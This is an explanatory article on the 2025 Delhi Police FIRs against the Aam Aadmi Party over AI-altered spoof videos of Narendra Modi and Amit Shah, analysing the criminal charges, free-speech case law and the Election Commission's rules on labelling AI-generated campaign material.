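# The Delhi Police case against the Aam Aadmi Party over AI-made spoof videos of Narendra Modi and Amit Shah (2025)

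## What was posted, who complained and what the police registered

In January 2025, about three weeks before Delhi's legislative assembly election, Delhi Police opened criminal investigations into the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) over AI-altered images and videos of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and its home minister, Amit Shah. AAP had posted some of the material on its official X account. Officials of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Modi and Shah's party, made the complaints. One of the videos was a scene from a 1990s Bollywood film with new faces and dialogue, so the case bears on when AI-made mockery of a politician is comedy and when it is forgery.

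The BJP governed India at the time, and AAP governed Delhi. AAP had won the previous two assembly elections there by landslides, leaving the BJP three seats in 2015 and eight in 2020, and the BJP had been out of power in Delhi since 1998, as Republic World's *Delhi Police Files FIR Against AAP Over AI-Generated Videos Of PM Modi* (2025) recounted. AAP's leader, Arvind Kejriwal, had resigned as chief minister in September 2024 after months in jail on corruption charges. His colleague Atishi replaced him, and he remained party leader. Delhi voted on 5 February 2025, and the BJP won 48 of the 70 seats to AAP's 22.

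The Delhi Police report to the Union Home Ministry, which Shah heads, rather than to Delhi's government. Delhi is a union territory, and Article 239AA of the Constitution, which gives it an elected assembly, excludes police and public order from that assembly's powers. One of the two men in the altered material was therefore the minister responsible for the force investigating it. The coverage from that week mentions no instruction from Shah or the ministry, and the arrangement is older than AAP. Still, it made police action against AAP easy to present as the BJP's doing, and Republic World noted that AAP had long accused the BJP of using the police in this way.

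The police registered First Information Reports (FIRs), which Indian police use to record an alleged offence and open an investigation. An FIR usually contains the complainant's version of events, and is not a charge in court or a finding of guilt. When the investigation ends, the police send a magistrate either a charge sheet naming the people they want tried or a report closing the case.

Police can register an FIR on their own authority only for a cognisable offence, which is one they can investigate without a court's permission. Defamation is non-cognisable, so police need permission to register an FIR, investigate or arrest anyone, as The Quint explained in its coverage of earlier defamation entries against Atishi and another AAP politician, Raghav Chadha. One of those entries also concerned an allegedly morphed picture, and the police recorded it as a non-cognisable report. The January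 2025 FIRs therefore had to allege more than damage to a politician's reputation.

The Supreme Court held in *Lalita Kumari v. Government of Uttar Pradesh* (2013) that the police must register a complaint that discloses a cognisable offence. The procedural code in force since July 2024 relaxes this rule for offences that carry at least three but less than seven years in prison. In those cases an officer may, with a superior's permission, first take up to fourteen days to check whether there is a case.

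### The *Diljale* clip and the post of 10 January

On Monday 13 January the BJP's Delhi unit posted a picture of Kejriwal as Mogambo, the villain of the 1987 film *Mr India*. In the caption it accused him of hating Purvanchalis, people with roots in Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh, whose votes both parties wanted. Kejriwal had alleged a few days earlier that fake voters from those states were applying to join Delhi's electoral roll.

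AAP answered in less than half an hour, according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Elections* (2025). Its reply was a reworked scene from *Diljale*, a 1996 film in which Amrish Puri, the actor who had played Mogambo, plays a character named Dara. In the new version Dara talks to a deepfake of Shah, as Oneindia's *Delhi Election* (2025) described it. (A deepfake is video, image or audio that someone has altered or generated with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not.)

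The Pioneer's *AAP, BJP coming up with memes, posters and spoof videos* (2025) gives the fullest account of the Hindi dialogue. Shah admits that he is afraid of losing, but says he is concentrating for now on opening his account, an idiom for winning a first seat. Dara asks where the groom is, meaning the BJP's candidate for chief minister, whom the party had not named, and whether Shah has ever seen a wedding procession without a groom. He says Kejriwal has done real work in Delhi, while Shah has only hurled abuse. When Shah protests that he might still open his account, Dara tells him to forget about even one seat. (The BJP held seven in the outgoing assembly.) The Pioneer also attributes an opening line, about defeat looming again in Delhi, to Kejriwal. That may be a mistake, since other descriptions of the clip have only Dara and Shah talking.

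AAP wrote in its caption, roughly, that the BJP was panicking at the sight of defeat in Delhi. The caption, which The Week (2025) reproduced, does not include a word such as "spoof" or "AI". It is unclear whether the video itself had an on-screen label. Journalists called it a parody or a spoof in their own words and did not mention one. In an earlier exchange of deepfakes from a web series, AAP and the BJP had each marked theirs as spoofs, according to *Deepfakes To Misinformation*, Rizwan's (2025) article for the fact-checking site BOOM.

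The police description is similar to the *Diljale* clip but does not match it exactly. An officer told the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, about a scene from a 1990s Bollywood film in which the villains had the faces of BJP leaders and the audio had been changed to a conversation about the Delhi polls. Replacing one person's face with another's in existing footage is called a face swap. Deccan Herald's *AAP faces FIR for posting AI-generated videos of Modi, Shah on X* (2025) carried the agency's report, which dated the posts to 10 and 13 January.

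The *Diljale* clip fits the officer's description in its date, the account, the decade of the film and the subject of the dialogue. But Dara is still recognisably Puri in the clip, and Shah is the man he berates. The officer also spoke of several BJP leaders, while descriptions of the clip mention only one. Rizwan wrote three weeks later that both Modi and Shah appeared as film villains, in more than one scene. None of these outlets names *Diljale* as the film in the FIR. It is the most likely candidate, and an officer summarising a complaint could easily confuse whose face was put on whom. AAP was releasing such clips quickly, though, and the police may have meant another one.

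PTI's report does not describe the post of 10 January, but it may be covered by one of the FIRs quoted in NDTV's *Delhi Police Files Complaints Against AAP Over "Inflammatory" Social Media Posts* (2025), an agency story. That FIR concerns material from 9 and 10 January, including allegedly fabricated photos of Modi, false claims about the prime minister and derogatory terms for the official residence. Politicians' houses were a recurring subject of the campaign. The BJP had been mocking Kejriwal's expensive renovation of the chief minister's residence as a "Sheeshmahal", a palace of mirrors, and AAP's supporters made the same charge against Modi. If those photos are the post of 10 January, it consisted of still pictures with claims about how the prime minister lived, rather than a film parody. The only evidence for the match is the date and the reference to pictures of Modi, and no outlet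 confirms it.

### One FIR or five

The reported number of cases grew over two days. At 04:54 on 14 January, Republic World reported one FIR, registered at North Avenue police station in New Delhi, and PTI still reported only one that evening. India TV's *Delhi Police files four FIRs against AAP over alleged defamatory posts* reported four. NDTV reported five, as did Hindustan Times' *AAP Faces 5 FIRs for Posting AI Videos of PM Modi, Shah* (2025), which dated them all to Monday 13 January.

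Most of these figures are consistent. Hindustan Times reported five FIRs, four over AI-generated images and videos and one over Kejriwal's remarks about migrants. India TV listed only the first four. PTI's single FIR is harder to reconcile with the other reports. The officer linked it to posts of both 10 and 13 January, but NDTV reported separate FIRs for the fabricated photos and the altered voice of Shah. PTI's sources may have combined several complaints, or spoken before the rest were public.

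During the same days, police at Govindpuri registered an FIR over Atishi's alleged use of a government vehicle for campaigning, which the Model Code of Conduct forbids. Some outlets reported this FIR alongside the series, but it is a separate case. The Code is the set of rules that the Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs India's elections, applies to parties and governments from the announcement of an election to its end. According to The Tribune's *FIRs against AAP leaders over doctored videos of Modi, Shah*, the FIR mentions only the public works engineer whose vehicle it was.

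The table follows NDTV's numbering of the five FIRs. The sections for the first FIR come from India TV, and those for the fourth and fifth come from Hindustan Times. BNS stands for Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code.

| FIR | Subject of the complaint | Sections reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A post with animated caricatures of political figures and "inflammatory" remarks about Modi and Shah | BNS 175, 299, 336(2), 336(4), 353; Information Technology Act 66C, 66D; Representation of the People Act 123(4) |
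| 2 | A post with a "morphed and fabricated voice" of Shah | None |
| 3 | Allegedly fabricated photos of Modi, 9 and 10 January | None |
| 4 | A post about Modi's residence and possessions from the account "AAPkaRamGupta" | BNS 61, 318, 336, 340 |
| 5 | Remarks by AAP leaders about people from Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, 9 January | BNS 3(5), 196 |

The *Diljale* clip probably belongs to the second FIR, which concerns Shah's voice and which India TV dates to 13 January. If so, the police registered the case on the day AAP posted the video and cannot have spent long on any preliminary check, and nobody has published the offences alleged over the film parody. The clip could instead fall under the first FIR, which lists forgery and cheating by impersonation. Those offences would suit a face swap, but "animated caricatures" is an odd way to describe footage of Amrish Puri.

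The complainant in the second FIR alleged an intent to spread hate and destroy communal harmony, which in India usually means peace between religious or ethnic communities. But the clip's dialogue, as reported in The Pioneer, is about seats, a missing candidate and bad language, and mentions no community. Either the complaint concerns another recording of Shah's voice, or the complainant used a stock accusation that the video does little to support.

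Accounts of the fourth FIR differ on what the post contained and who wrote it. Hindustan Times describes a doctored image of Modi with expensive items. NDTV describes a tweet by an AAP member containing false claims about luxury rooms in the prime minister's residence. India TV calls the person who posted it, Ram Gupta, a social media influencer, and says the post allegedly claimed that the refurbishment cost 2,700 crore rupees (27 billion). All three may be describing one post that had both a picture and text. It came from an account under Gupta's name, not the party's official one, so the offences listed for it, including cheating and forgery, do not necessarily apply to the film clip.

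The fifth FIR concerns remarks Kejriwal made at a press appearance on 9 January, not AI-made material. He alleged that a constituency of about 100,000 voters had received 13,000 fake applications, and the complainant took the remarks as a slur on people from Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. Hindustan Times reported that the FIR also mentions Atishi and Bhagwant Mann, the AAP chief minister of Punjab. The Mogambo picture came out of the same dispute, which the BJP pursued on X and at the police station on the same day.

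Some of the coverage attributes the sections to the wrong law. India TV places the first list under the Indian Penal Code, and Asianet Newsable (2025) quotes an officer citing that code. The BNS had replaced it on 1 July 2024, six months before the posts, and the officer in The Tribune's report cited the BNS. The section numbers also fit only the BNS, where section 299 covers outraging religious feelings and section 353 covers statements that stir up public mischief. In the old code, those sections dealt with culpable homicide and assaults on public servants, and a video on X could not amount to either.

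### The complainants and the state of the case

Two BJP officials made the complaints, and the coverage mentions none from Modi or Shah themselves. Udaipur Times' *FIRs Against AAP for Doctored Videos of Modi, Shah* (2025) attributes four to Brijesh Rai, office secretary of the party's Delhi unit, and one to Sanket Gupta, convenor of its election cell. Asianet Newsable gives the same split and adds that Gupta complained about a post meant to damage Modi's reputation before the election, which could match either the third or the fourth FIR.

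Hindustan Times attributes the complaints to an unnamed member of the election cell. These include the complaint about Kejriwal's remarks, which the other two outlets attribute to Rai. Rai ran the office and may also have belonged to the cell. That would reconcile the accounts, but none of the three outlets mentions it.

AAP dismissed the cases as a diversion and an abuse of state machinery. News coverage of the campaign gives no outcome for any of the five FIRs. In mid-January the police were still investigating. Rizwan's article of 4 February, the eve of the vote, mentioned the case over the film clips only as something that had happened the month before. It reported no notice to the party, no arrest, no charge sheet, no court order quashing the FIR and no closure by the police. Indian investigations can stay open for years without any public step, so the lack of reports is poor evidence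 of whether the police pursued the matter or dropped it.

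## The case for prosecution and AAP's reply

The offences alleged over the film clip have not been published, so the case against it has to be drawn from BJP officials' allegations and the sections police listed in the related FIRs. The complainants accused AAP of spreading falsehoods to mislead the public and damage the reputations of Modi and Shah before the election, according to Asianet Newsable and Hindustan Times.

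The argument for prosecution is serious because a governing party's official account carries more authority than an anonymous joke page. In the clip, Shah admits to being afraid of losing, which he never did in reality, and a voter might reasonably care whether one of the BJP's main strategists had privately given up on Delhi. People also download clips and forward them on WhatsApp, where the caption and account name disappear, and someone who hears only the sound has far fewer clues that it is a joke. With the vote so near, there was little time for a correction to reach people who had seen the clip.

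That is a reason to think the clip risky, but a conviction depends on definitions in the criminal code. Parliament carried most of them over from the code of 1860, whose drafters had cheques, wills and sales in mind. (Shah, as home minister, signed the statement of reasons for the new code.)

### Forgery and the use of forged records

Forgery is the offence closest to the usual complaint about deepfakes, that they are fake. Section 335 of India's *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* defines a false document or electronic record. Under section 336, making one is forgery if the maker has one of several aims, such as causing injury to a person. "Injury" includes illegal harm to reputation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the forger intends the record to harm someone's reputation or knows it is likely to be used for that.

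Section 336(4), the three-year offence, covers much the same harm as defamation, but police can investigate it without a court's permission. A complainant who wants an FIR over an insulting video therefore has a strong reason to call it a forgery.

A video file is an electronic record, and AAP transmitted this one. The prosecution would also have to prove that AAP's staff acted "dishonestly or fraudulently" and intended viewers to believe that the video came from, or was authorised by, someone who had no part in it.

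The requirement about authority would be a problem for the prosecution even if the clip were not a joke. Section 335 is mainly about who made a record, and its illustrations involve signatures, seals, cheques and wills. AAP released the clip under its own name, and a viewer who believed it was real would think that somebody had filmed Shah, not that Shah had made or approved the video. A prosecutor could answer that a voice recording is effectively a statement by the speaker, so a cloned voice is like a forged signature. That argument is reasonable for a fake voice message that arrives without context, but much weaker for a scene in which a character from a 1996 film, played by an actor who had been dead for twenty years, scolds Shah.

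Section 335 also covers a person who alters an existing electronic record in a material part without lawful authority. AAP altered a film, probably without asking its owners, and on this ground the prosecution need not show that AAP meant anyone to mistake who made it. This looks like the prosecution's better argument, but it must still show that the alteration was dishonest or fraudulent.

"Dishonestly" and "fraudulently" both have narrow meanings. The code defines acting dishonestly as intending wrongful gain or loss of property, and votes and reputations are not property. It defines acting fraudulently as acting with intent to defraud, but does not define "defraud". In *Dr Vimla v. Delhi Administration* (1963), the Supreme Court interpreted defrauding as deceit combined with injury to the person deceived, and it counted harm to reputation as injury. On that reading, the prosecution must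 show that AAP meant to deceive viewers and explain how those viewers were injured, when the damaged reputation would be Shah's rather than theirs.

To establish forgery, the prosecution has to prove intent in the usual way. The code's definition of "counterfeit" includes a presumption that would help the BJP, but sections 335 and 336 do not use that word. Under that definition, if one thing resembles another closely enough that a person might be deceived, a court presumes that the maker meant to deceive until the maker proves otherwise. For forgery, messages in which AAP's social media team hoped people would take the voice for real would be strong evidence of intent, as would an audio-only version circulated by the party. No such evidence has been reported.

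Section 340 punishes anyone who fraudulently or dishonestly uses a forged record as genuine, knowing or having reason to believe that it is forged. The penalty is the same as for forging the record. The section is most useful against people who pass on someone else's fake. It would cover the *Diljale* clip only if the clip was a forgery and AAP presented it as real. The caption, a taunt about the BJP's panic, did not present the scene as footage of a real conversation, but it did not state that the scene was fake either.

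### Cheating, impersonation and conspiracy

Under section 318, a person cheats by deceiving someone and so either fraudulently or dishonestly inducing them to part with property, or intentionally inducing them to do something they would not otherwise have done. In the second case, the act must harm, or be likely to harm, "that person", meaning the one deceived.

All nine of the statute's illustrations involve money, goods or land. An election case would have to rest on the wider wording about inducing an act, which would presumably be a vote. If a BJP supporter believed the clip, concluded that the party had no chance and stayed at home, the prosecution would have to show that staying at home harmed the supporter in body, mind, reputation or property. Harm to Shah would not count, because nobody deceived him. The lack of an "AI" label does not settle the matter, because although the section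 treats a "dishonest concealment of facts" as deception, "dishonest" again refers to property.

The case under section 66D of the Information Technology Act fails for the same reason, and for the film clip the section is only a possible ground. It punishes cheating by personation through a computer or communication device, with up to three years in prison. The BNS definition of personation includes "knowingly substituting one person for another", which seems to describe a face swap. But even a convincing face swap is not an offence under 66D unless it was used to cheat someone, who must have been both deceived and harmed.

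Criminal conspiracy, under section 61, is easier to prove in one respect. It requires an agreement between two or more people to do something illegal, or something legal by illegal means, and a party's media team can hardly produce a video without agreeing to. The code also defines "illegal" broadly enough to include anything that gives grounds for a civil lawsuit. If AAP used the film without permission, a prosecutor could try to base a conspiracy charge on the copyright infringement alone. That charge would have little to do with Shah's reputation, and a conspiracy to commit only a civil wrong or a minor offence carries at most six months in prison. For a heavier sentence, the prosecution would need to base the conspiracy on one of the other alleged offences.

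### Defamation and false statements about candidates

Defamation, section 356, fits the clip best, but it is not among the sections reported for the five FIRs. (Police did list it in a later case, with the same complainant and police station, over a Congress party video of Modi and his mother, according to BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother*.) The prosecution must show that someone made or published an imputation about a person, intending to harm that person's reputation or having reason to believe that it would. The imputation can be visual, and the code expressly provides that an ironic one may be defamatory, so saying that everyone knew the clip was a joke would not be enough to clear AAP.

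The clip imputes to Shah a fear of losing and a habit of abusing opponents. An imputation legally harms a reputation only if it lowers, in other people's estimation, someone's moral or intellectual character or their standing in their calling. Fear of losing an election hardly does that. The line about abuse comes closer, but two exceptions protect opinions expressed in good faith, one about how public servants do their jobs and the other about anybody's conduct on a public question. The illustration to the latter exception mentions canvassing for a candidate, which is what Shah was doing in Delhi. The defence is not automatic, because "good faith" requires due care and attention, but AAP would still have a strong argument that the line about abuse was an opinion about Shah's campaigning.

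Prosecution also faces a procedural obstacle, because a court can take up a defamation case only on a complaint by a person aggrieved or, for ministers, through the public prosecutor. The two party officials who went to the police would have to show that the clip defamed them or the BJP itself. An association can be defamed, so this is possible in principle, but it would be a different case from one about Shah.

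The election provision in India TV's list, section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, is the weakest on the list. It covers false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, or about a candidature, that are reasonably calculated to hurt that candidate's prospects. Modi and Shah sat in the national parliament, for Varanasi and Gandhinagar, and neither was a candidate in the Delhi assembly election. The dialogue mentions the BJP's candidate for chief minister only to point out that there was none.

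Section 123(4) defines a "corrupt practice", not a crime. A voter or candidate can cite it in a petition asking the High Court to overturn a winner's election. The nearest criminal offence is section 175 of the BNS, which India TV also listed. Like section 123(4), it covers only statements about candidates, and the only penalty is a fine.

The remaining allegation concerns communal harmony. Section 353 of the BNS punishes false information that is intended or likely to create enmity between religious, racial, language or regional groups, castes or communities, but it does not list supporters of rival parties. The section also covers false reports likely to cause public alarm, but only if that alarm may lead someone to commit an offence against the state or public tranquillity. A film villain's prediction that the BJP will win no seats is very unlikely to have that effect.

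### What AAP said in reply

AAP's public statements were about the BJP's motives and included none of these arguments. Asianet Newsable quoted a spokesperson who called the cases "a diversion from real issues concerning the public" and said the BJP feared AAP's popularity. In a statement quoted by Udaipur Times, the party complained of "selective use of power and abuse of State machinery". It predicted that police would register no cases against BJP leaders who, it alleged, were adding fake names to voter lists, deleting real ones and handing out cash and gifts. According to Lokmat Times' *Delhi Police Files FIR Against AAP Over AI-Generated Photos and Videos* (2025), AAP also called false cases the BJP's "standard SOP" (standard operating procedure) before elections. It expected arrests and raids targeting Atishi and Manish Sisodia, Delhi's former deputy chief minister, to follow.

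In these statements, AAP does not defend the videos as satire or free speech, nor does it deny posting them. Journalists made that defence instead. Oneindia's *AAP's AI Videos On Modi, Shah Lead to FIR* presented the case as part of a debate about the limits of creative liberty, and Rizwan described the altered dialogue as humorous. AAP may have made the same argument somewhere less prominent, or been saving it for court. With an election three weeks away, it also had good reason to prefer talking about voter lists. A free-speech defence would have been awkward, though, because AAP had just asked for the BJP to be prosecuted over a video.

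### The road video and the charge of selective policing

On 12 January, the day before the FIRs, Business Standard's *AAP files complaint against BJP for spreading fake video on Delhi roads* (2025) reported that AAP had complained to the Election Commission. The BJP's Delhi account had posted a video of a badly potholed road and presented it as a Delhi road. AAP said the road was in Faridabad, in the neighbouring BJP-governed state of Haryana, and attached screenshots of the posts and links to videos showing the real location. It asked for the video to be removed and for prosecution under section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, section 340 of the BNS and section 66 of the Information Technology Act.

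These grounds were no better than those in the FIRs against AAP. A pothole has nothing to do with a candidate's personal character, and real footage with a false location is not obviously a forged record. Section 66 covers dishonest or fraudulent interference with computers and data. But if AAP was right about the location, the road video was the more deceptive of the two, because its message depended on viewers believing something false about Delhi, while the *Diljale* clip works as a joke only for people who know it is fake.

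Business Standard mentioned no FIR against the BJP over the road, and neither did the reports on AAP's own cases that week. The absence of such reports is weak evidence of bias, because AAP wrote to the Election Commission while the BJP's officials went to a police station, and the police's duty to register a case arises when the information reaches them. The Commission's officers can pass complaints to the police. In the case over Atishi's vehicle, the returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, directed the police to register an FIR. If the police received the road complaint in this way and ignored it, AAP would have a good comparison. If nobody forwarded it, the difference may have more to do with where each party chose to complain.

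The BJP's own AI spoofs of AAP leaders would make a closer comparison, but the reports on the five FIRs mention no police complaint about them. Kejriwal complained of unequal treatment that week, though according to The Tribune he was talking about the vehicle case, not the videos. He said police immediately registered an FIR against Atishi, while BJP leaders gave out money, saris and gold chains without facing one.

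If AAP could show that the same police had turned away a comparable complaint against the BJP, that would be evidence of partiality and could help AAP in court. In *State of Haryana v. Bhajan Lal* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a High Court may quash malicious proceedings brought out of a private or personal grudge. But this evidence would not make the clip lawful, since Indian courts do not accept another person's escape from prosecution as a defence. It also would not establish that Shah or his ministry had given an order, because officers can favour the party that controls their ministry without being told to.

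### Article 19 and the ruling in *Imran Pratapgadhi*

AAP's best argument is probably the free-speech one it left out. Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to impose reasonable restrictions by law, but only on these grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to an offence. Neither falsehood nor the fairness of elections is on the list. To punish a political video for being untrue, a government has to connect it to one of the listed grounds, most obviously defamation if the video spoofs a minister.

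The Supreme Court has limited this power without removing it. In 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, it struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which punished grossly offensive messages and some knowingly false ones. That section would have been much easier to apply to the *Diljale* clip than the law of forgery. In 2016 the court upheld the law of criminal defamation.

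The most relevant decision since the FIRs is *Imran Pratapgadhi vs State of Gujarat*, which two judges of the Supreme Court of India delivered about ten weeks after them, on 28 March 2025. Pratapgadhi, a Congress member of parliament, had posted a 46-second video of a mass wedding in Gujarat with a poem playing over it. Police registered an FIR on a complaint that the poem set communities against each other. The judges quashed the case, finding that the poem mentioned no religion, caste or language and promoted non-violence. They also rejected the Gujarat High Court's view that it was too early in the investigation to step in.

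Under the judgment, a police officer considering offences such as promoting enmity or insulting religion must read or listen to the words and consider their meaning before deciding whether they disclose an offence. It is also "always appropriate" to hold the procedural code's fourteen-day preliminary inquiry when an offence qualifies for one and falls under a law that restricts speech. The senior officer whose permission is needed must normally give it.

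For a complaint like the one about Shah's voice, an officer would now have to play the clip and consider whether anything in it could turn one community against another. Nothing in the dialogue that The Pioneer reported could do so. The judges added that the effect of words alleged to promote enmity depends on how reasonable and strong-minded people would take them, not people who "always perceive criticism as a threat to their power or position". They also named satire and stand-up comedy among the forms of expression that courts must protect.

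Whether the ruling covers forgery is less clear. The judges listed offences that require an officer to read or hear the words, and all of them concern enmity or religious feeling. Police could argue that forgery is about making a false record and has nothing to do with opinions. The better answer is that section 336(4) functions as a defamation law when the alleged harm is to a politician's reputation, so it should get the same caution. The section's three-year maximum sentence puts it within the range for a preliminary inquiry. No court has settled the point in the AAP case.

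The upper limit leaves another gap, because the provision covers only offences punishable by "less than seven years". Forgery for the purpose of cheating and cheating someone out of property both carry up to seven years, so an officer could avoid the inquiry by adding either to the FIR. The judgment, as reproduced in the Supreme Court Observer's *Officers to ‘Read or Hear Words’ before Registration of FIR* (2025), is inconsistent on this limit, since one passage refers to punishments "up to 7 years". The judges' handling of the facts is more helpful, because they disregarded an offence with a seven-year maximum that the Gujarat police had included but that plainly did not apply.

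AAP could also cite the ruling if it asked the High Court to quash any of the five January cases, because the option of a preliminary inquiry already existed when Delhi Police registered them, and the FIR against Pratapgadhi dated from the same month. If the police had used the full fourteen days for a complaint made on 13 January, they would have had until 27 January to decide, nine days before the vote. That would be a slow response to a convincing fake, but registering an FIR does not remove a video.

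## The Election Commission's position: label AI material

The Election Commission can act against a campaign video much faster than a criminal court can, and it already had a rule on deepfakes when AAP posted its clips. It sent the rule to every recognised party on 6 May 2024, during a national election, following directions from the Delhi High Court in a public-interest case.

### The direction of May 2024

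In its press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the Commission appeared to ban deepfakes outright. It told parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video, and to remove fake content within three hours of learning of it. Its letter to the parties, reproduced by the legal website TaxGuru (2024), is narrower. It bars deepfakes that break existing rules, and synthetic material that reasonably appears authentic but "dishonestly or fraudulently" deceives recipients.

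Forgery law depends on the same two adverbs. The letter has no exemption for parody, but a joke that deceives nobody falls outside this wording. In the looser closing paragraph, the Commission told parties to refrain from any AI tool that "distorts information", which a hostile reader could apply to almost any face swap. The Commission named nobody to decide whether a disputed video breaks the rule, so a party that considers its clip lawful can leave it up past the three-hour limit and argue its case later.

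The letter may also explain why the first FIR against AAP included provisions about candidates, which hardly fit a complaint about Modi and Shah. The Commission cited sections 66C and 66D of the Information Technology Act, section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, and four sections of the old penal code on false statements about candidates, forgery, forgery to harm reputation and public mischief. Replacing the four penal code sections with their BNS successors gives every provision on India TV's list for the first FIR except section 299, on religious feelings. The complainant or the police probably worked from the Commission's letter.

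### The advisory of 16 January 2025

On 16 January, two or three days after the FIRs, which outlets date to either 13 or 14 January, the Commission wrote to the parties again. The letter was two pages long, according to Outlook Business' *EC Calls for 'Responsible Use of AI' in Delhi Election Campaigns*. It asked parties to clearly label any picture, video or sound recording that AI had created or substantially changed, using wording such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". It also asked them to include disclaimers in advertisements and promotional material that used synthetic content, according to ThePrint's *Label campaign material generated using AI* (2025). The May rule stayed in place. The Commission repeated its request that parties avoid manipulated AI content that spreads false information, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Maintain Transparency And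 Accountability'* (2025).

Several outlets connected the advisory with the AAP case. Joy (2025) opened *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* with the FIR, and BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content* presented the move as following the BJP's allegations. The timing makes a connection plausible, but none of the passages the press quoted from the advisory mentions AAP, the BJP or the police. The Commission gave general reasons, saying that synthetic media had become highly convincing, that parties were using more of it, and that it could affect voters' opinions and trust.

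The Commission also had reasons to act before the FIRs. Rajiv Kumar, then Chief Election Commissioner, had recently warned that deepfakes and misinformation could erode trust in elections, and AAP and the BJP were both using AI against each other. The agency report that ThePrint carried gives this background but does not mention the FIRs. The police cases may have led the Commission to send its letter sooner, but nothing public confirms this.

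Delhi Police designated Vikramjit Singh, a joint commissioner in the Special Branch, to monitor social media and text messages for deepfakes and misleading claims during the campaign, Joy reported. His force was investigating AAP and answers to Shah's ministry, so AAP had little reason to regard the monitoring as neutral. On 15 January, Delhi's chief electoral officer, R. Alice Vaz, took the milder step of launching a public register of election myths and facts, which her office announced in *The Chief Electoral Officer (CEO) of Delhi, Ms R. Alice Vaz, Launches* (2025).

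The Commission's known position is a general rule for all parties. No outlet reported that it sent AAP a notice over the videos, found that they broke the rules or ordered their removal. It had acted quickly on posts about Modi in 2023, when AAP tweeted about him on 8 and 9 November and the Commission sent the party a show-cause notice, a formal demand for an explanation, on 10 November, Outlook India reported. The lack of reported action in January 2025 does not mean that the Commission approved of the clips. The BJP's officials had gone to the police, and perhaps nobody asked the Commission for a ruling.

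### What the Commission could enforce

Article 324 of the Constitution gives the Commission the superintendence, direction and control of elections. In *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the article lets the Commission act on matters that legislation does not cover, but not contrary to legislation. The Commission can therefore tell parties to label videos, but it cannot make an unlabelled video a crime. In the key sentence of its January 2025 guidance, as Scroll quoted it, the Commission "advises" parties to take the necessary measures, although much of the press reported a requirement.

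The Model Code of Conduct gives such advice some practical weight. The Code is not a statute either, but it had applied in Delhi since the Commission announced the election on 7 January. It covered what parties posted online, as the Commission stated in *General Election to Legislative Assembly of NCT of Delhi* (2025). The Code limits criticism of other parties to their policies, programme, past record and work. It prohibits criticism based on "unverified allegations or distortion", and attacks on aspects of private life unconnected with public activities.

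Most of the *Diljale* dialogue is about Shah's campaigning and Kejriwal's record, subjects the Code allows. The BJP's best argument would be that inventing a confession for Shah is distortion. AAP could reply that a scene of a film villain scolding a home minister expresses a criticism rather than reporting what Shah said. The posts about Modi's rooms and possessions come closer to private life, though the cost of an official residence is a public matter.

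For a breach of the Code, the Commission can demand an explanation, censure a politician or bar them from campaigning for a few days, as it did to several leaders in 2019. A much heavier penalty, under paragraph 16A of the Election Symbols Order of 1968, is to suspend or withdraw the recognition that reserves a party its election symbol. The Commission can do this if a party refuses to observe the Code or follow its lawful directions, but it would be an extraordinary response to a missing label.

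AAP did not need the Commission's approval before posting. Political advertisements on social media must first go to a certification committee, but the Commission explained in its training slides for returning officers, *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), that it does not treat videos a party uploads to its own account as advertisements. The slides also set out how to get a post removed. A monitoring committee reports the post to the state's chief electoral officer, whose office passes it to the Commission's social media officers, and they write to the platform. Their request must identify the clause the post violates. Before 16 January, a request to remove the *Diljale* clip would have had to cite the rule on deception or the one on distortion, because the Commission had not yet asked for labels.

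### Labelling the film clip

AAP posted the *Diljale* clip three days before the advisory, so leaving it unlabelled broke no labelling rule at the time. If the clip stayed online after 16 January, AAP should arguably have added a label. The January advisory covered anything that AI had generated or significantly altered, including obvious parody, whereas the May direction applied only to deceptive material.

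Labelling the picture "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content" and adding a disclaimer to the post would have complied. The Commission also listed "Digitally Enhanced", but that would have been a poor description of a video in which Shah speaks invented lines, since it suggests that real footage had been improved. The Commission wrote "such as" before its three examples, which leaves room for other wording. "Spoof" alone might still not have been enough, because viewers could learn from it that a scene is a joke but not that AI made it.

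The Commission's labels have the opposite weakness, because viewers can learn from "AI-Generated" how a video was made but not whether the events in it happened. A party could put the same label on a reconstruction of a conversation it claimed had taken place. "AI-generated spoof" would have covered both points.

It is still unclear which clip the police meant. Outlook Business said the film spoof in the FIR put Shah's face on one character and that of Virender Sachdeva, the BJP's Delhi president, on another. This fits the police officer's mention of several BJP leaders better than most descriptions of the *Diljale* scene do, which makes it somewhat more likely that there was a second clip. The labelling advice would have applied to either clip.

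A label would have helped AAP against a forgery complaint, because "AI-Generated" across the frame is good evidence that the makers did not mean to deceive anyone. It would not be conclusive if, for example, the party had also sent out an unlabelled copy. The lack of a label is weaker evidence of an intent to deceive, because people often leave labels off jokes.

A label would have helped AAP less against a defamation complaint. It would have made clear that Shah had not really confessed to being afraid. But AAP presumably meant the line about Shah hurling abuse as a true criticism, which can damage a reputation just as much when a synthetic character says it. AAP would still have needed the exceptions for opinions expressed in good faith.

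### Stricter rules in October 2025

On 24 October 2025, shortly before the Bihar state election, the Commission replaced its general advice with specific labelling requirements. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area and, on a video, appear at the top of the screen. For audio, it must take up the first 10% of the running time. Parties must also name whoever generated the material, keep records of its creators and timestamps for the Commission to inspect, and remove offending content from their official accounts within three hours, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025).

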